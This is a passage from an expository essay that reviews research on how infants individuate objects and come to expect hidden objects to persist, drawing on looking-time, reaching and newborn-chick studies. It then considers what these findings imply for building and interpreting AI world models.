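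The 10-month-olds may have believed in one object that was sometimes a duck and sometimes a ball, but Xu and Carey suspect that they left open whether there was one object or two. Similarly, an adult who sees a leaf on the pavement in the morning and a leaf at about the same spot in the evening may not decide whether it is the same leaf.

### Boxes, stacked toys and words

Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor (2000), in *Bases for Object Individuation in Infancy*, measured reaching instead of looking. Infants saw one or two objects go into an opaque box and could then reach inside. The experimenters timed how long infants kept reaching while the box was empty, expecting those who thought an object was still inside to persist. Twelve-month-olds persisted even if they had seen the two objects only one at a time, but 10-month-olds did so only if they had seen both at once. Because this change occurs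 at the same age as in the original looking-time result, that result is harder to dismiss as a quirk of looking times.

In *Infants' ability to use object kind information for object individuation*, Xu, Carey and Welch (1999) put a toy duck on top of a toy car and tested whether infants would see the pile as two objects. Both toys were in plain view, so this is strictly a test of segmentation, like the problem of the horse and its rider. Twelve-month-olds and adults used what they knew about ducks and cars to divide the pile. Ten-month-olds divided it only if they had seen one toy move separately from the other.

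Infants can make this change earlier when they hear the objects named. *Infants Can Use Temporary or Scant Categorical Information to Individuate Objects* (Lin, Stavans and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Xu (2002) in which the experimenter named each toy as it emerged from behind the screen, saying "a duck!" for one and "a ball!" for the other. Nine-month-olds who heard two labels expected two objects. Spelke's explanation is that infants have one system for moving bodies and another for forms. In her account, the first normally prevails, so infants represent one body despite seeing two forms, but hearing two nouns leads them to use the forms as well.

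Xu and Carey had already found a possible link with word knowledge. They asked parents which of the words "ball", "bottle", "cup" and "book" their 10-month-olds understood. The 13 infants who reportedly knew at most one word looked for 10.1 seconds at two objects and 6.3 seconds at one. The 10 who reportedly knew two or three words looked for 6.0 seconds in both cases, much as the 12-month-olds did. Parents' guesses are rough evidence, and words may help infants form sortals, or infants may need the sortals before they can learn the words.

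Infants can also tell objects apart without the help of words. Lin and colleagues report that four-month-olds individuated two simple tools after watching an experimenter mash sponges with one and pick them up with the other. They also report that infants of nine or ten months expect two objects, without any help, if the two differ in some very broad way. Examples are a doll and a toy dog, or two identical balls if one moves by itself and a hand carries the other. These findings rule out the strictest version of the object-first hypothesis, on which "object" is the only sortal that 10-month-olds have. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which infants start with bodies and a few broad divisions among them and add everyday kinds at around their first birthday.

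### Younger infants and simpler events

Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, doubted that 10-month-olds were unable to count objects by their features. They thought Xu and Carey's task also required event mapping, in which infants have to remember an event with a screen and compare it with a later scene without one. In event monitoring, infants follow one continuing event and only have to notice whether its later part fits its earlier part. Wilcox and Baillargeon confirmed that infants fail an event-mapping task at nine and a half months and pass it at eleven and a half. In event-monitoring tasks, infants already used features at seven and a half months, and in Wilcox (1999), *Object individuation*, they did so at four and a half months.

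Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. In one of the monitoring tasks, a large ball goes behind a screen and a small ball comes out, although the screen is too narrow to hide both. Infants look longer than they would if nothing seemed wrong. But an infant would have as much reason to stare if it thought a single ball had shrunk as if it thought two balls could not fit behind the screen. The case of the rabbit and the ball was inconclusive for the same reason.

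Two other designs avoid this problem by showing infants that an object is missing. Nine-month-olds pass a simple task in which a block goes behind the screen, a ball comes out at the other side and stays in view, and the screen then drops to reveal no block. In an experiment by Wilcox and Chapa (2002), described by Lin and colleagues, a ball and a block came out alternately from behind a large screen, as in Xu and Carey's task. For some infants, a transparent panel stood behind the screen, so that when the screen came down they saw a lone ball through the panel. Infants of nine and a half months looked at the ball for longer than they would have if they had expected only one object. Infants tested without the panel did not. The panel is very unlikely to have taught infants anything about balls and blocks, so they must already have had the information.

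Wilcox and Baillargeon also dispute one of Xu and Carey's comparisons. When identical toys came out on both sides of the single screen, 10-month-olds looked at two objects for 7.1 seconds and at one for 4.8, as if they had expected one. Xu and Carey discounted this preference because it did not differ reliably from that of the baseline group, which looked for 11.1 and 10.6 seconds. But the toys were new to the baseline group, so it looked far longer at everything, which makes a difference harder to detect. The preference was reliable when compared with the same infants' looking times in the introductory trials. The criticism seems right, and it means that 10-month-olds could infer a single object from matching features at an age when they could not yet infer two objects from differing ones.

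### Two systems with different counts

An explanation has to cover the failures at 12 months, the successes at five or seven months, and a stranger result that Stavans, Lin, Wu and Baillargeon published in 2019. Twelve-month-olds saw two red cups, one with yellow stripes and the other with green dots, come out alternately from behind a screen. When the screen came down, they were not surprised to see one cup, which fits the earlier findings, but they were also not surprised to see no cup. Infants who had seen the same cup on both sides were surprised when it was gone. An infant who was merely unsure whether there were one or two cups should also have been surprised to find none, so the infants who saw two different cups seem to have had no expectation left.

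Stavans and colleagues explain this with two systems. Their account grew out of Baillargeon, Stavans and colleagues (2012), *Object Individuation and Physical Reasoning in Infancy*. The object-file system uses object files, temporary mental records that each follow one object through space and time and can hold its features. The physical-reasoning system classifies the event, for instance as one thing hiding another, and predicts how it will continue.

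The two systems exchange information but count objects differently. The object-file system opens a second file only if two appearances differ in category, such as human and non-human, or in broad location, such as behind the screen and beside it. The physical-reasoning system also uses features that the infant has learned are relevant to the type of event. For hiding events, these include size and shape by about four and a half months, pattern by seven and a half and colour by eleven and a half. This system applies Baillargeon's principle of persistence, so it infers a second object when a relevant feature changes.

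Suppose a 12-month-old sees a large yellow ball with red dots and a small green ball with pink stripes come out in turn:

| Moment | Object-file system | Physical-reasoning system |
|---|---|---|
| The yellow ball comes out on the left and goes back | One file: a ball, behind the screen, with its size, pattern and colour | One hidden thing, large and yellow with red dots |
| The green ball comes out on the right and goes back | Still one file, because this too is a ball behind the screen | Two hidden things, because a ball does not change its size and pattern by itself |
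| The screen stays up | One object | Two objects, and this count guides the infant's reactions |
| The screen comes down, which ends the event | No separate category under which to open a second file | Two objects, with a file for only one |
| The infant looks at the open stage | No record of the hiding event | No expectation about what should be there |

The infant keeps a record of a finished event only if the two counts agree. In the fourth row they don't, so the infant keeps no record. With a transparent panel behind the screen, the balls are still behind something when the screen drops, so the event continues and the infant still uses the count of two. If the green ball stays out beside the screen, the two balls fall under different categories of place. The object-file system can then open a second file, and the infant expects a ball behind the screen. If one object is a ball and the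 other a bottle, a 12-month-old has two categories from the start, but a 10-month-old does not.

On this account, the object file contains the ball's size and colours, and the physical-reasoning system gets them from there, but the object-file system doesn't use them to decide how many files to open. Adults sometimes behave similarly. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which a man dressed as a construction worker asked students for directions on a campus. Two people carrying a door passed between them, and behind it the man changed places with another young man in different work clothes. Most of the students didn't notice the change.

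### Testing the account with borrowed categories

Xu and Carey favour a different explanation of why categories matter. On their view, infants succeed when they can assign the two objects to different kinds, because they understand that a thing of one kind cannot turn into a thing of another. On the two-system account, any difference in category should be enough, even one that doesn't reflect a lasting property of the object. Lin and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 96 infants each.

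In the first, 14-month-olds saw two cylinders of the same size, one striped and one covered in stars. In one trial, a hand repeatedly placed one cylinder on a base, and in another it placed a base on the other cylinder. One cylinder had thus been supported and the other had been a support, though either could have played either role. The cylinders then came out alternately from behind a screen, which dropped to reveal only one. In a control condition, both cylinders had played the same role, or neither had touched the base.

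In the second experiment, nine-month-olds first saw two rows of objects at rest, such as three different shoes and three different cups. The middle shoe and the middle cup then came out alternately from behind the screen. For the control group, Lin and colleagues had swapped the middle objects, so that each row was mixed. In both experiments, some infants saw the same object on both sides of the screen as a comparison. The average looking times at the single object, in seconds, were:

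| Infants and preparation | Two different objects had come out | The same object had come out twice |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months, different roles | 24.2 | 14.8 |
| 14 months, no difference in role | 18.4 | 21.5 |
| 9 months, separate rows | 24.4 | 16.5 |
| 9 months, mixed rows | 16.2 | 17.1 |

The first experiment is strong evidence against the view that infants need kinds to tell objects apart, because having once been under a block does not make an object a different kind of thing. The second is weaker evidence, because a row of three cups may teach an infant something close to the kind "cup". It also excluded 29 infants who looked for the full 40 seconds allowed. Excluding the longest looks could have affected the result, though similar numbers were excluded from each condition (16 and 13).

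Neither experiment observes two systems directly. Lin and colleagues make a riskier prediction that would test for them more directly. If two such cylinders stand side by side and change places while a screen hides them, 14-month-olds should not notice, because without a separate category for each cylinder, the object-file system can't pass on to the physical-reasoning system which one has the stripes. They should notice the swap if the cylinders have first played different roles. An adult would find the swap obvious, so infants' failure to notice it would be hard to explain in other ways.

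### Do infants start with features?

Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer (2020), in *Why Not Just Features?*, argue that the account has one system too many. They go through six types of task and list the number of hidden objects that each system should register. The physical-reasoning count matches what infants expect in five of the six. The object-file count matches in three, and in all three the two counts are the same. In the sixth task, which has two balls, neither count matches because infants have no expectation. They conclude that the object-file system adds no successful prediction of its own.

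Hildebrandt and colleagues also question whether infants individuate objects at all. Infants might instead register patterns of features, learn how these patterns usually change, and be surprised by unfamiliar changes. For instance, when identical ducks come out from behind two screens, the extra edges between the screens make the scene look different from one with a single screen. An infant could learn what tends to follow each sort of scene without representing two ducks. As a proof of concept, the researchers point to neural networks that predict the next frames of a video and, on their reading, do not represent objects.

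*Coming from a world without objects* (Hildebrandt, Glauer and Kachel, 2020) proposes that children get from features to individuals by learning words such as "this" and "that". What a child calls "this" is "that" to someone across the room, and she masters the words only when she realises that both can refer to the same thing. That thing can't be a feature, because the choice of word depends on where the speaker is, not on what the thing looks like. Hildebrandt and colleagues argue that children learn in this way to pick out something by its place in space and time alone. Young children say "that" very early, but they learn to exchange the two words correctly much later.

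The count of five out of six is less damaging than it seems. The physical-reasoning count is two whether a 12-month-old sees a ball and a bottle or two different balls. Infants succeed with the first pair and fail with the second, so that count alone can't explain the difference. Hildebrandt and colleagues would reply that infants are more familiar with some changes of features than with others. But in the cylinder experiment, all the infants shown two different cylinders saw the same two patterns come out from behind the same screen, and none had seen either cylinder go behind a screen beforehand. The groups differed only in the roles the cylinders had played earlier. Seeing the cylinders move differently was not enough, because infants in one control group failed after watching a hand slide one cylinder about while the other stood still.

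Young infants also seem able to expect an object without expecting it to have particular features. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Wilcox and Schweinle (2002) in which an egg decorated with stars went behind a screen and a checkered block came out and stayed in view. When the screen dropped, infants of five and a half months were surprised to find nothing behind it, but not to find a second block where the egg should have been. By seven and a half months, infants were surprised by the second block too. The younger infants' expectation is easier to describe as an object file with little in it than as the prediction of a pattern.

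Non-human primates have shown similar abilities in individuation tasks, as Hildebrandt and colleagues mention, but they do not learn to exchange the demonstratives "this" and "that". Hildebrandt and colleagues could reinterpret the animal experiments in terms of features too, but this flexibility is as much a weakness of their view as a strength. Every visible difference in number is also a difference in features, and an account that allows any feature to matter excludes very little. With the three principles, we can at least predict which differences should matter, such as a gap in a path.

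The objection still matters because creatures with very different ontologies could have the same expectations, a point Hildebrandt and colleagues take from the philosopher Eli Hirsch. Infants who are surprised when adults would be may therefore divide the world differently, and looking times alone can't rule this out. A better test would use things that look alike and differ only in their history. A child might play with several identical-looking toy fire engines, only one of which has a working siren, and then choose whether to store them in a box with compartments that keep them apart or in one without. A child who picks the compartments understands that she could otherwise lose track of which engine is which. A researcher could similarly test an AI model with two identical objects and a record of what happened to each.

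### Bodies without kinds

If infants do represent individuals, they can use the three principles to pick out bodies but can learn very little from those principles about what the bodies are. Most questions people ask contain a sortal. From a world model that represented only bodies, a person could confirm that one continuous body had gone through the crusher, but could not find out whether the car was still there. Nor could they find out whether the thing on the pedestal is a diamond, even if the model had tracked it correctly all along (the case of a swapped diamond comes later). Infants learn everyday kinds months after they begin to follow bodies, with help from words and from seeing what things are for. A builder who gave an AI system the three principles would therefore still need another source for the kinds. Quine's rabbit example raised the question of whether picking out the same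 bodies is enough to fix the meanings of words.

The two-system account makes translation harder in another way. If it is right, a 12-month-old watching the two balls has no single count of the objects behind the screen, because one system has registered one object and the other has registered two. The infant represents the balls' colours, and these affect its reactions as long as the screen is up, but they do not affect the number of object files. An AI model could be similar. A probe might find a ball's colour in a network's internal activity, and changing that colour might even change some of the network's outputs, while the part that tracks the number of balls does not use it. Translating an answer about the number of objects would require knowing which part of the model the answer came from and which information that part uses.

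## Whether infants' object principles are innate, and why the answer matters for AI

The premise that infants divide the world into bodies before they speak doesn't depend on whether they learned to. The premise that an AI world model can divide it the same way depends more on how infants acquire this ability. If they learn it by looking around, a network that watches similar scenes may learn it too, but if evolution supplied it, ordinary video may not be enough to teach it.

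### What "innate" means

A capacity is innate if it is not learned. Nativists believe that infants' object principles are innate, and empiricists believe that infants derive them from experience by general learning. Both accept that genes do nothing without a suitable environment. Spelke (1998) explains in *Nativism, Empiricism, and the Origins of Knowledge* that they disagree about whether knowledge of things develops through encounters with them.

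Being innate is different from appearing early or being present at birth. Three-month-olds cannot yet reach for objects, but they could have learned a lot from three months of looking at them. Even a newborn could have learned something in the womb. An innate capacity may also appear long after birth. Most infants are between 10 and 20 weeks old when they begin to see depth by comparing the images in their two eyes, and this may be due to maturation alone.

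The psychologists Richard Walk and Eleanor Gibson tested animals that had grown up in the dark. They put each animal on a platform with a shallow step on one side and what looked like a deep drop on the other. A sheet of glass made both sides equally safe. Rats avoided the apparent drop the first time they saw it. Cats at first walked on both sides, but after a few days in the light they began to avoid the drop. They can hardly have learned this from walking on the glass, since every step they had taken there had been safe. Their vision had presumably needed time to start working properly.

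In reply to commentators on her *Précis*, Spelke revised her definition to allow for such cases. Under the new definition, a system is innate if it already works when the infant has its "first effective informational encounters" with the things the system applies to, and learned if such encounters shape it. The word "effective" excludes the cats' first days in the light. Nativists could also use it to explain away any failure by a young infant, so they need independent evidence that the infant's senses were not ready. Empiricists, in turn, need more than a change with age to establish learning. Spelke asks for evidence that different experiences lead to different knowledge.

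### Does longer looking show knowledge?

Most of the evidence for infants' object principles comes from measuring how long infants look at events. In *Who Put the Cog in Infant Cognition*, Haith (1998) asks how much of the cognition in such studies belongs to the infants and how much to the theorists, and calls the usual interpretation "much too rich". Much of the argument has been about an experiment in which infants looked longer at a rotating screen when it seemed to swing through a hidden box than when it stopped at the box.

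Susan Rivera and colleagues proposed that infants simply prefer the event with more movement, which *Object Concept* (Johnson, 2020) also mentions. Baillargeon's control group counts against the simplest version of this, since infants who saw the same two rotations without a box looked at them about equally.

A better alternative explanation is that infants look longer at the impossible event because part of it is familiar. Infants who have seen enough of an event prefer something new, but those still taking it in may prefer to see it again. The impossible event contains the full rotation that the infants already know. If adding the box gives them more to take in, they may prefer the familiar again, and would then look longer at the full rotation without expecting the box to stop the screen. Bogartz (2000) argues that infants' preference shifts from familiar to new events as they get more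 familiarisation trials. The number of trials could determine which event appears to surprise them.

The original experiment could not rule this out, because all the infants had got used to the same rotation. Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants to one of three events: a full rotation with no block, a shorter rotation that stopped at a block, or a full rotation that seemed to pass through a block. All the infants then saw these three events and a short rotation with no block. If infants look longer at impossible events, they should do so whichever event they had got used to, whereas the effects of familiarity and novelty should differ between the groups. Bogartz and colleagues concluded that novelty and familiarity determined the looking times.

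Spelke had already questioned whether Bogartz's methods were sensitive enough to detect an expectation. She also objects more broadly that the critics explain one experiment at a time. In an experiment by Karen Wynn, for example, infants saw objects go behind a screen one after another and looked longer if the wrong number was there at the end. Haith suggested that the sight of each object might linger in the infants' visual system. Spelke answers that in adults, such traces last less than a tenth of the time this would require. Lingering traces also can't explain how infants perceive the hidden middle of a rod, which they have never seen.

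The rotating-screen experiment is doubtful evidence by itself that young infants represent hidden objects, because familiarity could explain its results, but other evidence supports the claim. Johnson cites experiments in which infants reach in the dark for an object they saw before the lights went out, and recordings of coordinated bursts of electrical activity in infants' brains while an object is hidden.

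In *Perception of Object Persistence*, Bremner, Slater and Johnson (2014) accept that infants respond to hidden objects but do not think this requires innate principles or reasoning. When a ball rolls behind a screen, one edge of the screen covers it bit by bit, and the other later uncovers it in the same way. On their account, such cues show that the ball still exists, and infants gradually get better at using them.

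Their main evidence comes from experiments with a ball that moves back and forth behind a screen. After habituation, infants see the ball without the screen, moving either on an unbroken path or on a path with a gap where the screen had been. Six-month-olds look longer at the broken path, which suggests they had perceived an unbroken one. Four-month-olds look longer at the unbroken path, so they seem to have perceived a ball that stopped existing for a while. If the screen is only slightly wider than the ball, four-month-olds also look longer at the broken path, while two-month-olds have no preference. Four-month-olds also seem to perceive an unbroken path behind a wide screen if the ball moves faster there, but they have trouble with diagonal paths, which their eyes may not follow well.

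If infants simply applied a principle of continuity, the width of the screen and the slant of the path should not matter. A nativist can reply that infants have the principle but lose track of the ball before they can apply it. Bremner and colleagues concede that this could fit their data but prefer their own account, which they consider simpler. But, as Spelke argues, simplicity doesn't automatically favour either side, because a theory that credits newborns with less has to explain more learning later.

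Bremner and colleagues would explain the rotating screen in a similar way. On their account, infants perceive that the box persists as the screen covers it, then detect the same kind of anomaly as when two visible objects pass through each other. But the box is out of sight when they detect the anomaly, so infants must somehow represent it and its position. Both this account and Spelke's therefore require infants to represent a hidden body, though they differ on whether infants reason from innate knowledge of bodies. The shared requirement is more important for a comparison with AI world models.

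### Infants who look correctly and search wrongly

At six months, infants look longer at impossible events involving hidden objects, yet they will not lift a cloth to get a toy. Baillargeon proposed that they cannot yet combine lifting the cloth with reaching for the toy. If so, they should succeed once the actions are easy. In a 1997 study that Spelke describes, Yuko Munakata and colleagues trained infants to retrieve a toy by pulling a blanket or pressing a button. They then put a transparent or an opaque screen in front of either the toy or an empty stage. With the transparent screen, infants pulled or pressed more if the toy was there. With the opaque screen, the toy's presence made no difference, even though the infants had the skill to retrieve it.

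In another experiment that Spelke describes, an object moved into infants' reach, sometimes after passing behind a screen too far away to obstruct them. The infants only had to reach straight for the object, but its brief disappearance severely disrupted their reaching. Shinskey, Bogartz and Poirier (2000) also found no support for the combined-actions explanation, and they consider their results consistent with young infants having no object permanence.

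Once infants search for hidden objects, they make a different mistake. An experimenter hides a toy at place A, and the infant finds it. The experimenter then hides it at place B while the infant watches, but the infant often reaches for A again. Researchers have replicated this "A-not-B error" hundreds of times in infants of 8 to 12 months. Piaget thought infants of this age still regard an object as an extension of their own actions. Johnson describes other explanations. Adele Diamond attributes the error to weak short-term memory and difficulty in suppressing a practised movement, and Baillargeon considers manual search a poor measure of what infants know at this age. Linda Smith and colleagues produced the error without hiding a toy, which suggests that it has more to do with habits of reaching than with ideas about objects.

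Munakata proposes a connectionist (neural-network) account in which an infant's representation of a hidden object is a pattern of activity that varies in strength, and different tasks require different strengths. A weak representation may be enough for a two-and-a-half-month-old to notice that an event is odd. Reaching for an object in the dark, at five to seven months, takes a stronger one. Searching under a cover, at eight to ten months, takes a stronger one still, because the visible cover competes with the hidden toy for the infant's attention. The A-not-B error could result from similar competition, if the infant's memory of the toy at B is too weak to override a well-practised reach towards A.

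If a visible screen weakens the memory of what is behind it, as this account holds, turning off the lights should help infants reach for the hidden object. Munakata tested this by briefly hiding a moving object from six-month-olds with a screen, a blackout, or both. Infants reached more often after a blackout than after the screen alone, with the lights on. When both hid the object, they reached as often as after a blackout alone. Other comparisons between light and dark are harder to interpret because, as Shinskey and Munakata (2003) point out, the tasks often differed in other ways too, such as whether the hidden object made a sound.

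Supporters of the graded account usually attribute the increase in strength to experience. Spelke accepts the idea of competition but suggests that infants may represent hidden objects at every age and gradually learn to attend to them. The blackout result fits both views, but it makes the question of whether an infant "has" object permanence less useful, because the answer depends on the task.

### Newborns and the half-hidden rod

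If infants learn to perceive hidden objects, newborns should fail at it. Alan Slater and colleagues (1990) repeated the experiment with a moving rod behind a block on infants less than three days old. Four-month-olds look longer at a broken rod afterwards, but the newborns looked longer at a complete one, as if they had seen two separate pieces. Two-month-olds have no preference after the standard display, but Scott Johnson and Richard Aslin found that infants this age perceive a single rod if the display makes it easier to see that the two ends move together.

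Newborns might therefore be unable to perceive a hidden connection, or unable to see the motion that would reveal it. When Eloisa Valenza and colleagues (2006) showed newborns a rod in stroboscopic motion, jumping rapidly from one position to the next, the newborns treated the rod as complete. Spelke takes this as a sign that the superior colliculus, a part of the brain below the cortex, does the processing. Giorgio Vallortigara, a neuroscientist who wrote a commentary on Spelke's *Précis*, concludes that the mechanism is innate but human newborns do not yet perceive slow motion well enough for it to show.

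Johnson reaches the opposite conclusion from much the same studies. Johnson argues that most evidence indicates newborns do not perceive partly hidden objects, and that nobody can have a working concept of a hidden object without perceiving that one thing can hide another.

Valenza's result seems to deserve more weight than a count of studies would give it, because a success needs some mechanism to explain it, while newborns can fail for many reasons. Improving the display doesn't always help, since Slater, Johnson, Kellman and Spelke had given newborns better information about depth without effect. But Valenza's result shows only that newborns can connect the two visible ends of a partly hidden object, which is much less than expecting an object to persist when it is completely out of sight.

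### What visual experience adds

Johnson's best evidence for learning comes from infants' eye movements. When a ball moves behind a screen, six-month-olds often look at the far side before it comes out. Four-month-olds do this less often, but after a few trials in which the ball moves in full view, they do it about as often as six-month-olds. The effect is gone after half an hour. Johnson infers that infants need many such experiences over weeks or months to learn something lasting. But the trials may have only briefly reminded infants where to look, which would also explain why the effect fades.

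How infants look at objects also seems to affect what they perceive. Three-month-olds who scan a display efficiently tend to perceive a half-hidden rod as complete, whereas those who fix on a few places tend to see separate parts. Handling objects may help infants learn to use colour and shape to tell objects apart. In a study by Amy Needham, the three-and-a-half-month-olds who explored objects most actively were the most consistent in treating two touching objects that looked different as separate. Both findings are correlations, and they might arise because more mature infants do better at everything.

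Johnson also describes evidence for maturation. Five-week-old macaques anticipate a hidden object's reappearance about as often as four-month-old humans, and they improve much faster afterward. Other visual abilities develop about four times as fast in macaques as in humans, so five weeks for a macaque would correspond to about 20 weeks for a human infant. If only the amount of visual experience mattered, macaques should not be so far ahead of humans of the same age.

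### Chicks whose objects jumped from place to place

Researchers can't raise human infants in a world without hidden objects, but they can raise chicks in one. Soon after hatching, chicks imprint on a moving object and then try to stay near it. Lucia Regolin and Vallortigara kept newly hatched chicks with a cardboard triangle that nothing ever covered. When the chicks later saw a half-hidden shape for the first time, a triangle with a bar across its middle, they treated it as a whole triangle, preferring it to the same visible pieces with a gap between them.

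*Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (Wood, Ullman and colleagues, 2024) extended this method to completely hidden objects. The lead researcher, Justin Wood, raises chicks in chambers where displays show a virtual room. In the first experiment, eight chicks hatched in darkness and spent four days with a red virtual object that never went behind anything. Even their food was loose grain in transparent troughs, because a heap of grain does not behave like an object. Then two virtual screens rose from the floor, and the object moved behind one of them. During the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the screen hiding the object. In a harder version, one of the screens moved to the object, covered it and carried it back out of sight. Seven of the eight chicks passed this test too.

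The second experiment gave four of its eight chicks evidence against object permanence. For these chicks, an object that went behind one screen always reappeared from behind the opposite screen, without crossing the space between. For the other four, it always reappeared from behind the same screen. Both rules were equally predictable, and the chicks saw thousands of examples. In the test, the object went behind a screen and stayed hidden. All eight chicks waited mostly at the screen where it had disappeared. The two groups behaved almost identically, even though one had always seen the object reappear from behind the opposite screen.

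Four chicks per group is a small sample, though they averaged more than 1,600 trials each and the effect was large. A more serious limitation is that the second experiment used only the easier test, which a chick could pass by staying close to where it last saw the object. The harder test in the first experiment makes this explanation less likely, because the object disappeared in the middle of the room and the chicks went to the side.

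Experience can also affect object permanence. Wood and colleagues cite earlier work in which chicks that had seen an object make visible jumps later showed impaired object permanence. By Spelke's test, a difference in experience that leads to a difference in knowledge is evidence of learning. But the jumps may have disrupted the development of an existing ability instead of teaching the chicks a different rule, much as closing one of a kitten's eyes can damage its vision.

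The chicks' expectation must come from something that happens before they see objects. Wood and colleagues point to retinal waves, spontaneous activity that spreads across the retina before the eyes open. Like objects, the waves are bounded, hold together and move on connected paths. The developing brain strengthens connections between neurons that fire in close succession, and in simulations, neural networks that use this kind of learning rule on such waves develop priors that are useful for vision. On this account, the chicks would have learned from data that their own brains generated. Brains may also have critical periods, after which some of what they have acquired is hard to change.

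Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on theories of the brain, considers another explanation more likely. In *Woods' new preprint on object permanence* (2024), he distinguishes parts of the brain that learn from scratch, such as the cortex, from parts that he thinks don't, such as most of the brainstem. Wood's explanation concerns the priors or early training of a learning system, whereas Byrnes hypothesizes that the superior colliculus (called the optic tectum in birds) keeps a map of the animal's surroundings. For each direction, the map holds an estimate of how likely it is that something there is worth looking at or approaching. New visual input updates the estimates, and when things visibly move, the estimates move with them. Such a map would keep the chick near the screen where the object disappeared. The map works well only in a world where objects don't teleport, but its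 rule would stay the same however often the chick saw them do so.

Byrnes calls this a hunch and does not know whether the superior colliculus can shift its estimates in the required way. He also says he has no idea whether thousands of examples over four days is a lot or a little for a learning system. Elsewhere he uses the chicks to argue against the claim that children learn object permanence from adults who treat objects as permanent. That argument holds whichever explanation is right, because the chicks had no such adults around them. But chicks are not human infants, and Wood and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for animals that mature more slowly.

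### Learning object properties from ten images

Empiricists need a learning method that could plausibly learn the principles from what infants see. In *Modeling infant object perception as program induction*, Fränken, Lucas and colleagues adapted a general method already used to model how people learn concepts and language. The system receives ten frames of a simple animation. A neural network converts each frame into a grid of code numbers, so that a small block might get the code 1 and a large block the code 4. For each code, the system makes a bitmask, which is a grid of ones and zeros that marks where the code occurs. It then searches for short programs that predict how the bitmasks change.

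The programs combine arithmetic with operations on bitmasks, such as moving one sideways or finding where two overlap. The system evaluates each program H by Bayes' rule, where D is the animation:

P(H | D) ∝ P(H) P(D | H).

The first factor on the right is the program's prior probability, and the second measures how well the program accounts for the animation. Suppose a small block moves right, passes behind a larger one and reappears. The program "move one step right in every frame" predicts every frame in which the block is visible. The system can also fill in missing data, and this program accounts best for the whole animation if the block still exists while hidden. The system therefore comes to represent a hidden block without a built-in rule that objects persist.

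Fränken and colleagues tested their system on eight small worlds. When two blocks moved together, the system found one object, and when only one of them moved, it found two, as infants do. It also learned a rule for a block that melted, so it was not limited to things that keep their shape. It had more difficulty with a block that went behind another and never came out.

The results show that a suitable learner can succeed with very little data, but it is less clear that this learner began without assumptions about objects. One of its basic operations moves a whole bitmask without changing its shape, so programs for rigid motion are short and easy to find. A learner whose basic operations changed each pixel separately would need much longer programs to describe the same animation. The system also finds a separate program for each world, whereas infants in experiments apply their expectations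 to toys they have never seen. Fränken and colleagues note that they trained the neural network separately from the program search and that they have yet to try more complex scenes.

### Spelke's case and her critics

In 1998, Spelke thought that the truth about object representation probably lay between the extremes. She considered the evidence for innate knowledge strongest for depth perception and faces, and noted that no experiment had settled whether newborns could represent partly hidden objects. Her 2022 book, *What Babies Know*, makes a stronger case for innateness because several kinds of evidence now support it. Infants represent hidden objects before they can handle objects, newborns perceive a half-hidden rod as whole if it moves in the right way, and chicks succeed without relevant experience.

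There is also a possible mechanism for innate object principles. In fetal mice, spontaneous activity in the retina produces patterns like those the animal will later see as it moves around. Spelke speculates that similar activity before birth might simulate the movements and collisions of solid bodies.

Several commentators on Spelke's *Précis* find her account too nativist. Vincent Reid argues that a fetus could learn from light entering the womb. Spelke replies that rats and chicks kept in the dark before and after birth perceive the world at least as well as human newborns. She agrees that experience probably shapes the fetal brain, but suspects that the most important experiences are those the brain generates itself.

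Karen Adolph and Mark Schmuckler object to "rich interpretations" of evidence as meagre as looking time. Spelke answers that experiments on reaching support all the findings about objects that she cites. She adds that her interpretation isn't rich, because the system she describes can't tell a toy duck from a shoe. Her claim about reaching seems too strong. Infants do reach for objects in the dark, but their failures with opaque screens show that looking and reaching can give different results.

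David Moore and David Lewkowicz hold that researchers should treat every kind of stimulation as potentially crucial until they have ruled it out. Spelke considers this standard impossible to meet because no experiment can remove all stimulation from a living animal. Moore and Lewkowicz also define learning as any functional change that results from experience. Spelke replies that a concussion from a fall can change how someone thinks, but that change isn't learning.

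This dispute is partly about words. If retinal waves train the chick's brain to expect lasting objects, Spelke would call the expectation innate, because the chick has not yet encountered any objects. Someone with a broader definition of learning could call it learned. An AI developer needs to know what training data the expectation requires, and in this case it would not come from ordinary video.

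The three principles may also have different origins. The chick experiments test persistence and continuity, but not whether chicks would give up the contact principle after seeing thousands of objects push each other from a distance.

### Three possibilities for AI

Suppose first that infants have the principles only because of evolution, and no amount of ordinary looking would produce them. Developers would then have to build them into an AI system, either in its architecture or through special training. Wood and colleagues propose a "prenatal" phase in which a network trains on internally generated data, such as simulated retinal waves, before it receives visual input from the world. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) takes up this idea. Vallortigara adds that the timing may matter, because some of the chick's innate preferences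 are active only briefly in early life.

The chicks show that an animal can have object permanence without the relevant experience, but this does not establish the first possibility, that experience could not have taught it. A chick has to keep up with its mother within days of hatching, so evolution may have built in something that chicks could have learned, but not in time. Vallortigara makes the related argument that an animal able to inherit a mechanism has little reason to risk the mistakes of learning it.

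The chicks also show that a fixed principle can cause errors, since those whose object jumped between screens kept waiting in the wrong place. A network with an equally rigid principle would make bad predictions wherever the principle failed, and people would then be tempted to loosen it. But a rigid principle would help legibility, because the system would keep representing the same kinds of things after further training.

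If Byrnes is right, the principle may not be part of what the brain learns. A builder who copied this would add a fixed tracking routine next to a learned world model. The routine could produce infant-like behaviour while the learned model represented the scene in some other way. People could read the routine's map, but that would not help them read the learned model.

The second possibility is that infants learn the principles from ordinary visual experience. If so, networks trained on similar data should learn them too. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) and *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) bear on this prediction. Similar data might not be enough, however, because infants also have a particular way of learning. Priors also helped the program learner, which needed only ten images partly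 because it could describe rigid motion so briefly. A network with different priors might need far more video, or might predict the same video without representing objects.

On the third possibility, the principles are innate because they are useful for dealing with solid bodies. Spelke argues that ancient cognitive systems tend to centre on abstract concepts that help in many environments. An inherited concept of "plant" is more likely than one of "coconut", because it would also help descendants that live where there are no coconuts. "Object" is useful almost everywhere. If evolution favoured the concept for this reason, training could too, since a system that has to predict or handle solid bodies can save a lot of work by treating each one as a single lasting thing. Builders could also put the principles in directly, and it would then matter little whether human infants learn them.

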